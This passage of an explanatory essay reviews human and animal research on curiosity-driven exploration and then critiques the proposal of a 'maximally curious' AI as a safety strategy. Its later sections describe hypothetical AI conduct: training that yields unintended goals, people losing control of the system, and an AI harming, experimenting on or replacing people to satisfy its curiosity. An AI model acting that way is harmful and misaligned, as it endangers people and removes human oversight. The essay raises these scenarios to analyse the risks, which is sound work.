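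Learning progress predicts a peak in the middle too, since people stop improving at tasks they have mastered and cannot improve at tasks far beyond them. A preference for middling difficulty therefore fits several theories at once. Random events separate the four measures better:

| If curiosity follows | Random pictures that are new | Random outcomes that look familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Interest lasts | Interest lasts |
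| Novelty | Interest lasts until the pictures repeat | Interest fades |
| Information gain | Interest fades once the person knows the odds | Interest fades once the person knows the odds |
| Learning progress | Interest fades once predictions stop improving | Interest fades once predictions stop improving |

### Infants and trivia questions

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of boxes on a screen. The front of each box rose and fell repeatedly, sometimes revealing an object such as a toy truck. Each box had its own probability of showing its object. They used a simple statistical model to calculate how surprising each event was, given what the infant had seen so far. If the object has appeared ten times out of ten, an eleventh appearance has a surprise of 0.13 bits, and an empty box has a surprise of 3.6 bits.

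A display ended when the infant looked away for more than a second. Infants were least likely to look away at events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, which the model had given a probability of 42%. They were more likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. A rise of one standard deviation in the squared surprise made looking away only 5% more likely. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes at a time, the increase was 43% for a model that also took account of which object had come before.

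The results are evidence against a plain surprise reward, under which infants should have paid the most attention to the least probable events. But they do not show that infants avoid noise. A box that shows its object at random half the time gives about 1 bit of surprise at every reveal, which is close to the amount the infants preferred, even though there is nothing more to learn from the box once the odds are clear.

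Adults show a similar curve when they judge their own knowledge. Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), gave 19 students 40 trivia questions. The students guessed each answer silently, rated their curiosity about it, and stated their confidence P that the guess was right. The curve that best fitted their ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

in standard deviations from each student's own average. It gives −0.49 for a student with no idea of the answer and −0.88 for one who is certain. In between it peaks at about 0.52, when P is 46%. In further experiments, students spent more tokens or waiting time on the answers they were more curious about. When they had guessed wrong, they also remembered those answers better one to two weeks later.

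P(1 − P) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and it is as large for a coin toss as for a capital city that a person is 50% sure of. The curve therefore tracks how uncertain a person is, whether or not more data would remove the uncertainty. Trivia questions cannot be used to separate these two kinds of uncertainty, because they all have answers that a person could learn.

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* contrasts the human curve with many artificial agents' rewards, which keep growing with novelty. It suggests that agents often need mechanisms that cap extreme errors and emphasize learning progress. A cap alone would not be enough, because it might steer an agent away from a television that gives 8 bits per press, but a television with only two pictures would still give 1 bit per press forever.

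### Monsters without a rule

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people give up on something they cannot learn in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. Their 382 participants played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each try, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the food, and the rule was harder in each successive family. In the fourth, the program chose the food at random every time.

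After 15 practice tries with each family, the players had 250 free choices. The researchers asked 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and announced a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they wished. Random choice would give each family 25%:

| Family | Players asked to learn | Players free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides the food | 20.6% | 33.0% |
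| Two features vary, one decides | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features decide together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

On average, players who were trying to learn made about 92 of their 250 choices from the family in which there was nothing to learn, and the other players made about 59. These averages do not show how many people got stuck.

A player with a perfect memory could have given up on the random family early. If each of the two features has two possible values, the family contains only four different monsters, so at least 11 of the 15 practice tries repeat a monster already seen. The chance that no monster's food changes between tries is at most 1 in 2,048. Real players do not remember every try, and the request to learn about all four families gave them a reason to expect a rule in each. The request also helped them learn the other three families. Of the players asked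 to learn, 88 mastered all three, compared with 52 of the others.

Ten and colleagues then looked for a formula that predicted each player's choices. The best one gave each family a score of

w₁ × (recent share of correct guesses) + w₂ × (recent change in that share)

with weights fitted separately for each player. It beat formulas with only one of the two terms for 71% of the players asked to learn and 74% of the rest. Players who mainly followed their error rate drifted towards the random family after about 80 choices, and 35% of them mastered all three learnable families. Among players who mainly followed their progress, 64% did. Following progress may have caused the better results, though people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow.

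Children also seem to respond to progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. The characters followed predictable but noisy patterns, and the children could switch characters at any time. They preferred characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress. The same two influences appear in the title of a study of adults, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*.

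"Learning progress" can mean several things. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that the usual formula may not be the best, and that the size of a change should count regardless of its direction, as it does in MAGELLAN. They add that new experiments will be needed to find out which version people use.

### Fifty random pictures

The random monsters soon became familiar, unlike the images on a television. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave people a source of randomness that kept showing them new things, and many of them kept going back to it.

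The 57 participants moved through a network of pictures by clicking one of three disks below each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that could only lead back to the start. One disk under the fourth picture on the path led to the random part, which consisted of the other 50 pictures, each equally likely to appear. There, two disks led to another random picture and the third always led back to the path, so participants could leave at any time.

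Each participant had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Without telling them, the researchers had made two of the goals almost impossible to reach, so everyone found the same one each time. It was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

Modirshanechi and colleagues call the expectation of finding a better goal than the one already found "reward optimism". After the first round, the 2-franc group had good reason for it, because finding the 4-franc goal at once would have earned them up to 8 francs more over the remaining four rounds. The 4-franc group had already found the best goal, so it had no financial reason to explore.

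Optimism clearly affected how people searched. Those who had found a lower-value goal searched longer before returning to it and spent a larger share of their steps among the random pictures. In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth, and the data were 3.7 times as likely under no trend as under a trend. Even in the 4-franc group, some people kept visiting the random part.

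Many participants had learned the way toward the goal. When the researchers asked them to draw the network afterwards, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and each of its links appeared in at least 75% of the drawings.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four versions of one learning algorithm to find out what people were following. Three versions received an intrinsic reward, one each for novelty, information gain and surprise. The fourth received none but began with optimistic estimates of the reward from each action. They fitted each version to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the remaining third. Novelty gave the best predictions in all three groups, and information gain came second overall. With novelty, the algorithm predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared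 with 33% for guessing. Optimism changed how much people explored but had little effect on which measure fitted best.

Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test learning progress separately. They group it with information gain because both fade as experience accumulates, and they expect their conclusion to hold for both. They also warn that their algorithm has about 30 adjustable parameters and may summarize people's behaviour without describing how they think.

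Two features of the task may exaggerate how persistent the distraction was. New pictures take a long time to run out, because a player needs about 225 random moves, on average, to see all 50. Nobody knows whether people would have kept going back once every picture was familiar. The 2-franc group also had better goals left to find, so a player who suspected that one of the 50 pictures led to them had a reason to keep looking. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing to search was rational for this group, and object only to how much of the search went into the random part. The 4-franc group is better evidence of distraction for its own sake, and that group was less drawn to the random part.

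The two experiments are consistent if people are drawn largely by novelty. Players who were free to choose picked familiar-looking random monsters slightly less than an even share of the time, while new-looking random pictures kept attracting people. The players who tried to learn about the monsters were the exception, but the researchers' request gave them a reason to persist. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people were also drawn to novelty. In more than 40% of trials, they chose a new option over a familiar one that gave a reward 50% of the time, even though experience suggested that the new option would do so only 20% of the time.

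Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that the random part of their experiment is more like switching TV channels, where each click brings up something different, than watching grey static. They also compare it to endless scrolling on social media. The belief that people resist the noisy TV comes from thinking of static. People may be fairly safe from a noisy TV that runs by itself, but much less safe from one they control.

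### Answers nobody needs

People will also risk pain for information that is useless to them. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) left 54 students in a room with ten pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. The students thought they were waiting for the real experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, when coloured stickers showed which pens were live, students clicked about three on average, one safe and two live. When the stickers did not show this, they clicked about five.

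In another experiment, people faced 48 buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most of the buttons were unmarked and about 28 when most had labels. People who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In a test with hidden pictures of insects, people who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice revealed fewer pictures and felt happier.

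Clicking an unlabelled pen, like reading a page of the book of random symbols, reveals a fact that is useless once the student leaves the room. An agent rewarded for information gain would click every unlabelled pen once and then stop. The students did not go that far, probably because the shocks hurt. But their extra clicks suggest that people are drawn to settling a question even when the answer is of no use to them. If so, human curiosity shares a weakness with the information-gain reward as well as with novelty.

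Outside the laboratory, people seem to ask mostly about things they already know something about. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, studied 15 communities on the discussion site Reddit. They used posts and comments from 2020 to 2022 to build a network of each community's beliefs about what causes what. The networks contained about 15 million cause-and-effect pairs in total. They then collected "why" questions from the titles of 2023 posts. On average, 91.7% of the nouns in these questions were already in the community's network. The questions were also more likely to concern causes than effects, and they clustered around the network's central concepts.

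The information-gap theory predicts this, whereas a pure novelty reward would favour the other 8.3%. But the overlap is less striking than it sounds, because networks of this size probably contain most common nouns. It would show that curiosity in particular starts from existing beliefs only if it were higher for "why" questions than for other titles. People also post questions that they expect others to answer, which favours familiar subjects.

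People's questions also reflected their values. In the community about dating, more than 18% of positive nouns appeared in "why" questions, compared with 10% of negative ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that people want to understand good outcomes so that they can repeat them, a motive that none of the four measures includes.

### Fruit flies in the dark

Animals also explore without any obvious reward. An October 2026 paper by Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, which has the same title as the zebrafish study mentioned earlier, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, compares 20 intrinsic rewards with the behaviour of fruit flies. In recordings by another group, nine flies walked on a floating ball in darkness with their heads fixed. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

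The researchers trained a simulated fly with each reward in turn and then placed it on a simulated ball, without sight or smell. Nine of the 20 methods produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. For the others, the researchers measured how well they could predict the next turn from the agent's internal activity and, separately, from its movements:

| | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movements | Ratio |
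|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", was the best match overall and came closest to reproducing how much the flies differed from one another in their preference for left or right. The agent receives the number of a "skill" and earns reward when a second network can tell from the agent's observations which skill it is using, while its actions stay as varied as possible. The agent learns several distinct ways of behaving. DIAYN is not a curiosity reward in the sense used here, because the reward does not depend on whether the agent's predictions about the world improve.

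Never Give Up, which rewards novelty within and across episodes, was the curiosity method closest to the flies. Judged on internal activity alone, it was closer than DIAYN, so the ranking depends on how much weight the ratio and the variety between individuals deserve.

A fly on a ball in the dark has almost nothing to investigate, so this experiment is better evidence about the habits that a reward leaves behind than about what attracts an animal's interest. The same paper cites studies of mice that are more relevant to noise. Mice preferred highly variable sights and sounds whether or not they were learning anything, and the preference persisted or even grew once they were familiar with how the stimuli worked. We would expect the same preference from an agent rewarded for surprise.

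### People as a benchmark

No single measure explains human exploration. Novelty best fitted people's behavior in the random-picture experiment, while error rate and learning progress together fitted best in the monster experiment. The pen experiment suggests that people like to settle questions even when the answers are of no use to them. Surprise alone was the worst explanation, because very improbable events put infants off and because it fitted the random-picture results less well than novelty or information gain.

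People also differ in what their curiosity follows, so an engineer who wants an agent to explore "like a person" would have to choose which kind of person to imitate. Some of the monster players followed their progress and others followed their mistakes. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* notes that levels of exploration vary widely between people, and that researchers may misidentify the mechanisms behind exploration if they look only at groups.

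Copying people would therefore not remove the noisy-TV problem. But people do eventually stop watching, and they have several ways to disengage that the agents in earlier sections mostly lack.

People can get bored with something that still surprises them. After a hundred random photographs, the next one is new in every detail, but a person also sees it as another random photograph. Schmidhuber used "boredom" for a reward that shrinks as the agent's world model improves. That reward doesn't shrink for an agent watching random images on a television, because its model can't learn to predict them. An agent could imitate human boredom by counting kinds of experience as well as single pictures, but deciding which experiences belong together is difficult, as it is for any novelty reward.

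That account of boredom is a conjecture, since none of these experiments measured boredom. Boredom did not shorten the 2-franc group's searches within five rounds. It can also encourage harmful curiosity. The students with the pens were waiting with nothing else to do, which may be why some of them clicked pens they knew would hurt.

People also have other goals, such as eating, sleeping and catching a train, that compete with curiosity. Experiments remove most of this competition. The monster players had to complete 250 choices and earned the same dollar whatever they chose, so by choosing the random family they gave up only the chance to learn something else. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that the time or effort exploration takes could change how much people explore. In their model, the weight on curiosity could also change with the value of the goal a person had found. An agent with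 a fixed β gives curiosity the same weight before and after it finds the best reward available.

The third advantage is a sense of what can be learned, which people get from earlier experience. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes research by Liquin and Lombrozo in which people's curiosity depended partly on whether they thought exploring further would teach them something, and work by Metcalfe and colleagues suggesting that people are most curious when they feel on the verge of learning. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* uses the pattern of raindrops as an example of what could trap a child who attended only to surprise. People who have watched rain on a window know that seeing one drop will not help them predict the next.

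This sense is a guess about the world and can be wrong. The players who kept returning to the random monsters probably relied on it, because puzzles that people set usually have answers.

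## Whether an AI's curiosity drive would aim at understanding

Boredom and other things to do limit people's curiosity. An AI built above all to be curious might have neither limit. Elon Musk has proposed building such an AI and argues that its curiosity would make it safe for people.

### The case for a maximally curious AI

When Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said in a live audio talk that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He reasoned that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would find a world with people in it much more interesting than one without. He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with moral rules, because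 somebody would have to decide whose morality to use (quoted in blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023).

Musk still makes the argument, with large qualifications. In July 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind but wanted to be there to see it either way (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, but that people would not stay in control of it. In August he told employees that AI would inevitably become impossible to control (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*).

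Musk discussed curiosity again in an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. In the Chinese translation, published as TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he says that a curious AI would be willing to foster humanity to see what it becomes. He also says that an AI a million times more intelligent than people would probably not care about them. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, unless the second was about AIs in general.

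It is unclear how xAI would make an AI curious. When Patel asked about xAI's technical approach, Musk talked about testing an AI's designs against physical reality and tools for tracing its mistakes to their origin, but he did not describe a curiosity reward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

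The argument needs four premises:

1. Training can give an AI a lasting drive to be curious.
2. That drive would aim at understanding.
3. An AI with such a drive would go on finding people interesting.
4. It would treat well whatever it finds interesting.

Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities". If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. If one of them failed, people might still be safe, but for some reason other than the AI's curiosity.

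### What training rewards and what an AI comes to want

A reward shapes an agent's policy during training, but the agent's goal is whatever it pursues afterwards, including in situations that training never covered. For an ideal agent like AIXI, maximizing reward is the goal by definition. But a neural network keeps only the habits and preferences that earned reward, and several different preferences can earn the same reward.

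Alexander's main objection to the idea that training can instil curiosity is that even if an AI passed every test of curiosity, its trainers still wouldn't know what it wanted. He imagines such an AI uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons.

The same problem can appear with the five devices. Suppose an agent trains in rooms that contain only unfamiliar puzzle boxes and gets a reward for each rule it works out. The best policy is to press each new box once and move on. At least five drives would produce that behaviour, and they separate only when a television and the book of random symbols appear:

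| What the agent has come to want | What it does with the television and the book |
|---|---|
| To work out rules | Ignores both, once it knows that they follow no rule |
| To be surprised | Keeps pressing either one |
| To see things it has not seen before | Watches until the pictures repeat, and reads the whole book |
| To press every button once | Presses each once and stops |
| To please its trainers | Whatever it expects them to praise |

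Alexander's own examples are more alarming. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system could do best by destroying the solar system, because an empty one leaves nothing to be uncertain about. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent chose a black screen for much the same reason. Another AI, curious only about things that already exist, might stop people from having children because new people would complicate its work.

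Trainers can rule out some of these drives by making training more varied. If the training room has a television, for example, an agent driven to seek surprise would reveal that drive by watching it. But each test exposes only the drives that cause bad behavior in that test, and no test in training can safely show what an AI would do once it could dismantle a planet.

The experiments with curious agents provide little evidence about this gap, because researchers mostly tested the agents in the same environments they were trained in. Researchers could learn more by training agents with memory on puzzle boxes alone, fixing their weights, and only then adding the television and the book.

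### Dull things that fit the definition

Even if an AI acquired exactly the drive its designers had written down, their definition might be wrong. Alexander suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very boring satisfies the definition unusually well. He gives the example of a definition based on complexity. People may be more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than people, so the AI might eventually replace people with noise.

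The agent experiments support him most clearly on surprise, because random observations repeatedly distracted agents that sought it. Static that never repeats can also distract agents that seek novelty, and the language model rewarded for new word sequences padded its mathematics with idle chat.

His example is a weaker objection to information gain and learning progress, which largely discount noise. The book of random symbols and endless rearrangements of silverware are dull things that do satisfy those rewards. The evidence for this is calculation and thought experiments, because none of the experiments let an agent choose between something like the book and something worth understanding. His suspicion is well supported for the simplest formulas and plausible for the better ones.

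Musk also demands that the AI seek the truth, which should discourage a different failure, settling for observations that it has faked. He told Patel that a deluded AI would only think it understood the universe, and that physics is the one thing an AI cannot fool. But an AI needs more than a commitment to truth to decide which truths are worth having. Every symbol in the book is a fact, and an AI that recorded the position of every pebble on a beach would believe nothing false.

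### Whether people would stay interesting

An AI seeking to learn would plausibly keep people around. One press reveals everything about a puzzle box, whereas people learn, invent things and respond to one another, so there is always more to find out about them. An AI that wanted to learn as fast as possible might therefore protect complex systems it could not yet predict, such as living, intelligent ones.

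Patel responded to Musk's comparison with rocks by saying that people may be more interesting than rocks, but not as interesting as whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. This is a better argument than the comparison with Mars because it compares a small gain with the loss of something unique. However, it assumes that the AI already has resources far beyond Earth. It also explains only why the AI would keep the information, which a detailed record might preserve without people.

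The formula for information gain roughly describes how interest would fade. If there are d separate quantities to learn about a subject, the n-th observation adds about d/(2n) nats for large n. Suppose there are a million quantities to learn about people and a thousand about some kind of crystal. An agent that always chose the observation with the larger gain would make about a thousand observations of people for each observation of a crystal. With a thousand equally complicated kinds of crystal, people would get half of its attention. With a million kinds, they would get 0.1%.

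Under this formula, the AI never completely loses interest in people, and new inventions and customs would give it more to learn. But it could spend 0.1% of its time studying people without keeping all eight billion of them alive.

Alexander compares human flourishing to an experiment with a known result. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other work, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. After studying happy people for a thousand years, he suggests, an AI might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizards.

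The AI might also be interested in the wrong aspect of people. Alexander imagines that if the growth of fingerprints turned out to be the least predictable thing about people, and their food the most predictable, an AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

Alexander himself predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and run large numbers of simulations that each take little compute. A simulation can't reveal anything its author left out, so an AI with an imperfect model of people would still have something to learn from real ones. That protects people somewhat at first, but less as the model improves. An AI might also destroy something before looking closely enough to find it interesting.

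### Interest is not the same as care

Alexander argues that people might not benefit even if they stayed interesting to a curious AI, just as fruit flies seldom benefit from the curiosity of the scientists who study them. The AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a comparison.

The even split is what statistics would recommend. Suppose an AI can study N people and wants to know how much some hardship changes their lives. It imposes the hardship on n of them and leaves the rest alone. If σ² measures how much people vary within each group, the variance of its estimate is

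σ² × (1/n + 1/(N − n))

This variance is smallest when n is half of N. With 100 people, an even split gives 0.04σ², while imposing the hardship on only ten gives 0.11σ², so the estimate is much less precise. The formula has no term for the harm. Human researchers have ethics committees and their own consciences to stop them from running such an experiment, but an AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no equivalent.

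Some questions, such as how human history would continue without interference, can be answered only by leaving people alone. Musk's hope that an AI would want to see what humanity becomes seems to depend on curiosity of this kind. This curiosity would protect people from experiments, though an AI could satisfy it by leaving one population undisturbed and experiment on the others. It also wouldn't make the AI helpful, just as a naturalist filming a starving animal may not feed it because that would spoil the record.

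Patel pointed out to Musk that people, for all their interest in the universe, are not trying to expand the chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people have created protected areas for chimpanzees although they could exterminate them. People have also used chimpanzees in medical experiments. Sympathy has done much to protect the animals, and a maximally curious AI might not have any. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a looser account of the Isaacson interview, summarizes Musk's hope as an AI that regards human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution, but researchers may destroy even samples they value highly.

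Patel also objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists had discovered new science. They sought the truth about physics while working for murderous governments. Musk answered that a scientist stuck inside such a system does not necessarily believe in it. That may be true, but in saying so Musk concedes that someone can be very good at finding out how the world works without making it any better.

### Investigating without being curious

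Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticize a different hope, which is that any sufficiently intelligent AI would become curious by itself. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that an effective AI has to investigate things it does not understand. But it can calculate which investigations are worthwhile, without enjoying any of them. The quantity it needs is the value of information:

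value of information = expected result of the best choice after looking − expected result of the best choice without looking

Suppose the room of five devices also contains a safe with a prize worth 10, and the agent has one try at opening it. In one version the combination is the number of the puzzle box's rule. In another it is the symbol on the first page of the book. If the combination is the rule, a blind guess succeeds one time in 16 and is worth 0.62 on average, while an agent that has pressed the box is certain of 10:

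| Observation | Information gain | Value if the rule opens the safe | Value if the first page opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A television picture | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| The first press of the puzzle box | 4 bits | 9.38 | 0 |
| The first page of the book | 8 bits | 0 | 9.96 |
| Any other page | 8 bits | 0 | 0 |

An agent that made this calculation would read the one useful page and close the book. None of the curiosity rewards would lead an agent to do this.

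An obvious objection is that some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have calculated. A person might dig up an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a mind can learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to lead to something valuable, and make a policy of investigating them. If one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000, digging up a patch is worth 2 on average, and the mind should dig whenever that exceeds the value of the effort.

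Such a mind would also eventually stop exploring. Suppose an agent has more levers than it could ever try, each giving a fixed reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If it must decide in advance how many to try before settling on the best one, it should try 44 if it has 1,000 pulls (4.4% of them) and about 1,400 if it has a million (0.14%). Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake. It uses one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then, without getting bored, turns the rest of its billion galaxies into the best cheesecake it found.

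In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three meanings of "curiosity": something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help with working out the world. An effective AI needs the behaviours, but it wouldn't necessarily value discovery as people do or have the drive. Soares adds that even an AI with a curiosity drive would have more efficient ways to satisfy it than keeping people around.

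These arguments do not directly refute Musk, because he wants to build curiosity into an AI rather than wait for it to appear. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* also makes a more relevant claim, that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation. This fits poorly with the essay's example of an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to start valuing happiness because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that truly valued discovery would refuse to stop valuing it. The claim is more convincing for an AI that has the drive without valuing it, as a person can have a craving they would rather not have.

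One commenter on Soares's essay expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because a drive lets an agent improve before it is intelligent enough to plan its investigations. Agents that never reach a distant reward by chance have this difficulty. Another commenter argues that curiosity emerges only where it raises reward, which requires novelty, memory and enough time for the agent to benefit from what it learns. Many copies of one network that pool their experience might not need curiosity. Each copy could keep acting on a single hypothesis, and the shared network could learn from the copies that succeed.

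The two comments are compatible. Designers could use a curiosity reward early in training and reduce its weight to zero once the agent can plan for itself. The resulting AI would be capable, but curiosity would no longer give it a reason to keep people around.

### Giving curiosity some company

One suggestion among AI safety researchers is to combine curiosity with a drive to pay attention to people. Otherwise, a curious AI could study pebbles forever, or Rule 110, a simple program that turns a row of 0s and 1s into endlessly complicated patterns. Human infants seem to have built-in responses to faces and speech that direct their curiosity towards other people, and an AI could have something similar.

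A drive that responded to faces and voices would make it more likely that people remained the subject of the AI's curiosity, but a television showing random faces could satisfy it. An AI that attended closely to people could also do so by experimenting on them. To care about their welfare, it would need a further drive. Maximal curiosity was supposed to avoid the problem of specifying such a drive and getting an AI to acquire it.

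Others would replace or supplement curiosity with empowerment, which rewards an agent for being able to reliably bring about many different outcomes. A television with 256 channels that the agent can choose between gives it 8 bits of control, while one that shows random pictures gives it none, so an agent seeking empowerment would avoid the noisy TV problem. However, an AI can often gain control over outcomes by taking it away from people, so rewarding empowerment could be more dangerous than the novelty seeking it is meant to fix.

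Alexander would start with an AI that follows instructions, so that its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An owner who started with a maximally curious AI could not change course this way. He accepts that understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI, as long as its safety doesn't depend on that goal alone. But he also says that nobody yet knows how to give an AI any goal reliably, including obedience, so his alternative has an unsolved problem too.

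### How far game agents can stand in for such an AI

The agents in mazes and video games differ from the AI that Musk describes. Most were still in training when researchers studied them, so the curiosity formula was still rewarding them. A language model in use usually has fixed weights and receives no reward. A flaw in the formula might therefore never become part of the model's goal. If the model had trained with a reward for surprise in places without static, it could come to like hard problems but ignore static when it later encountered some. This makes the noisy TV a less certain forecast of how such an AI would behave, but it also makes the right kind of curiosity harder to instil, because even a flawless formula would not guarantee a good goal.

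Language models also learn what curiosity is from human writing, whereas a game agent starts with only a formula. Training that rewards curious behaviour might strengthen the ordinary human idea of curiosity, rather than an odd one such as locating every atom. This supports Musk's proposal. He seems to expect writing to shape AI. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he told Isaacson people should put fewer dystopian scenes about AI on the internet. But human writing is also full of curiosity about gossip, disasters and cruelty. Soares also warns that an AI may be good at predicting how people talk about an emotion without being motivated by that emotion as a person would be.

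Game agents are also small. A more capable AI should avoid some of the traps they fall into, but not the problem of being rewarded for surprise itself. Small agents are also harmless in ways a superintelligence would not be, since none of them could scan a person, run an experiment on a city or decide to rewrite its own goals. Their behaviour is evidence about whether curiosity leads to understanding, but not about whether a curious AI would keep people alive or treat them well. The nearest evidence on that is how people treat the animals they study.
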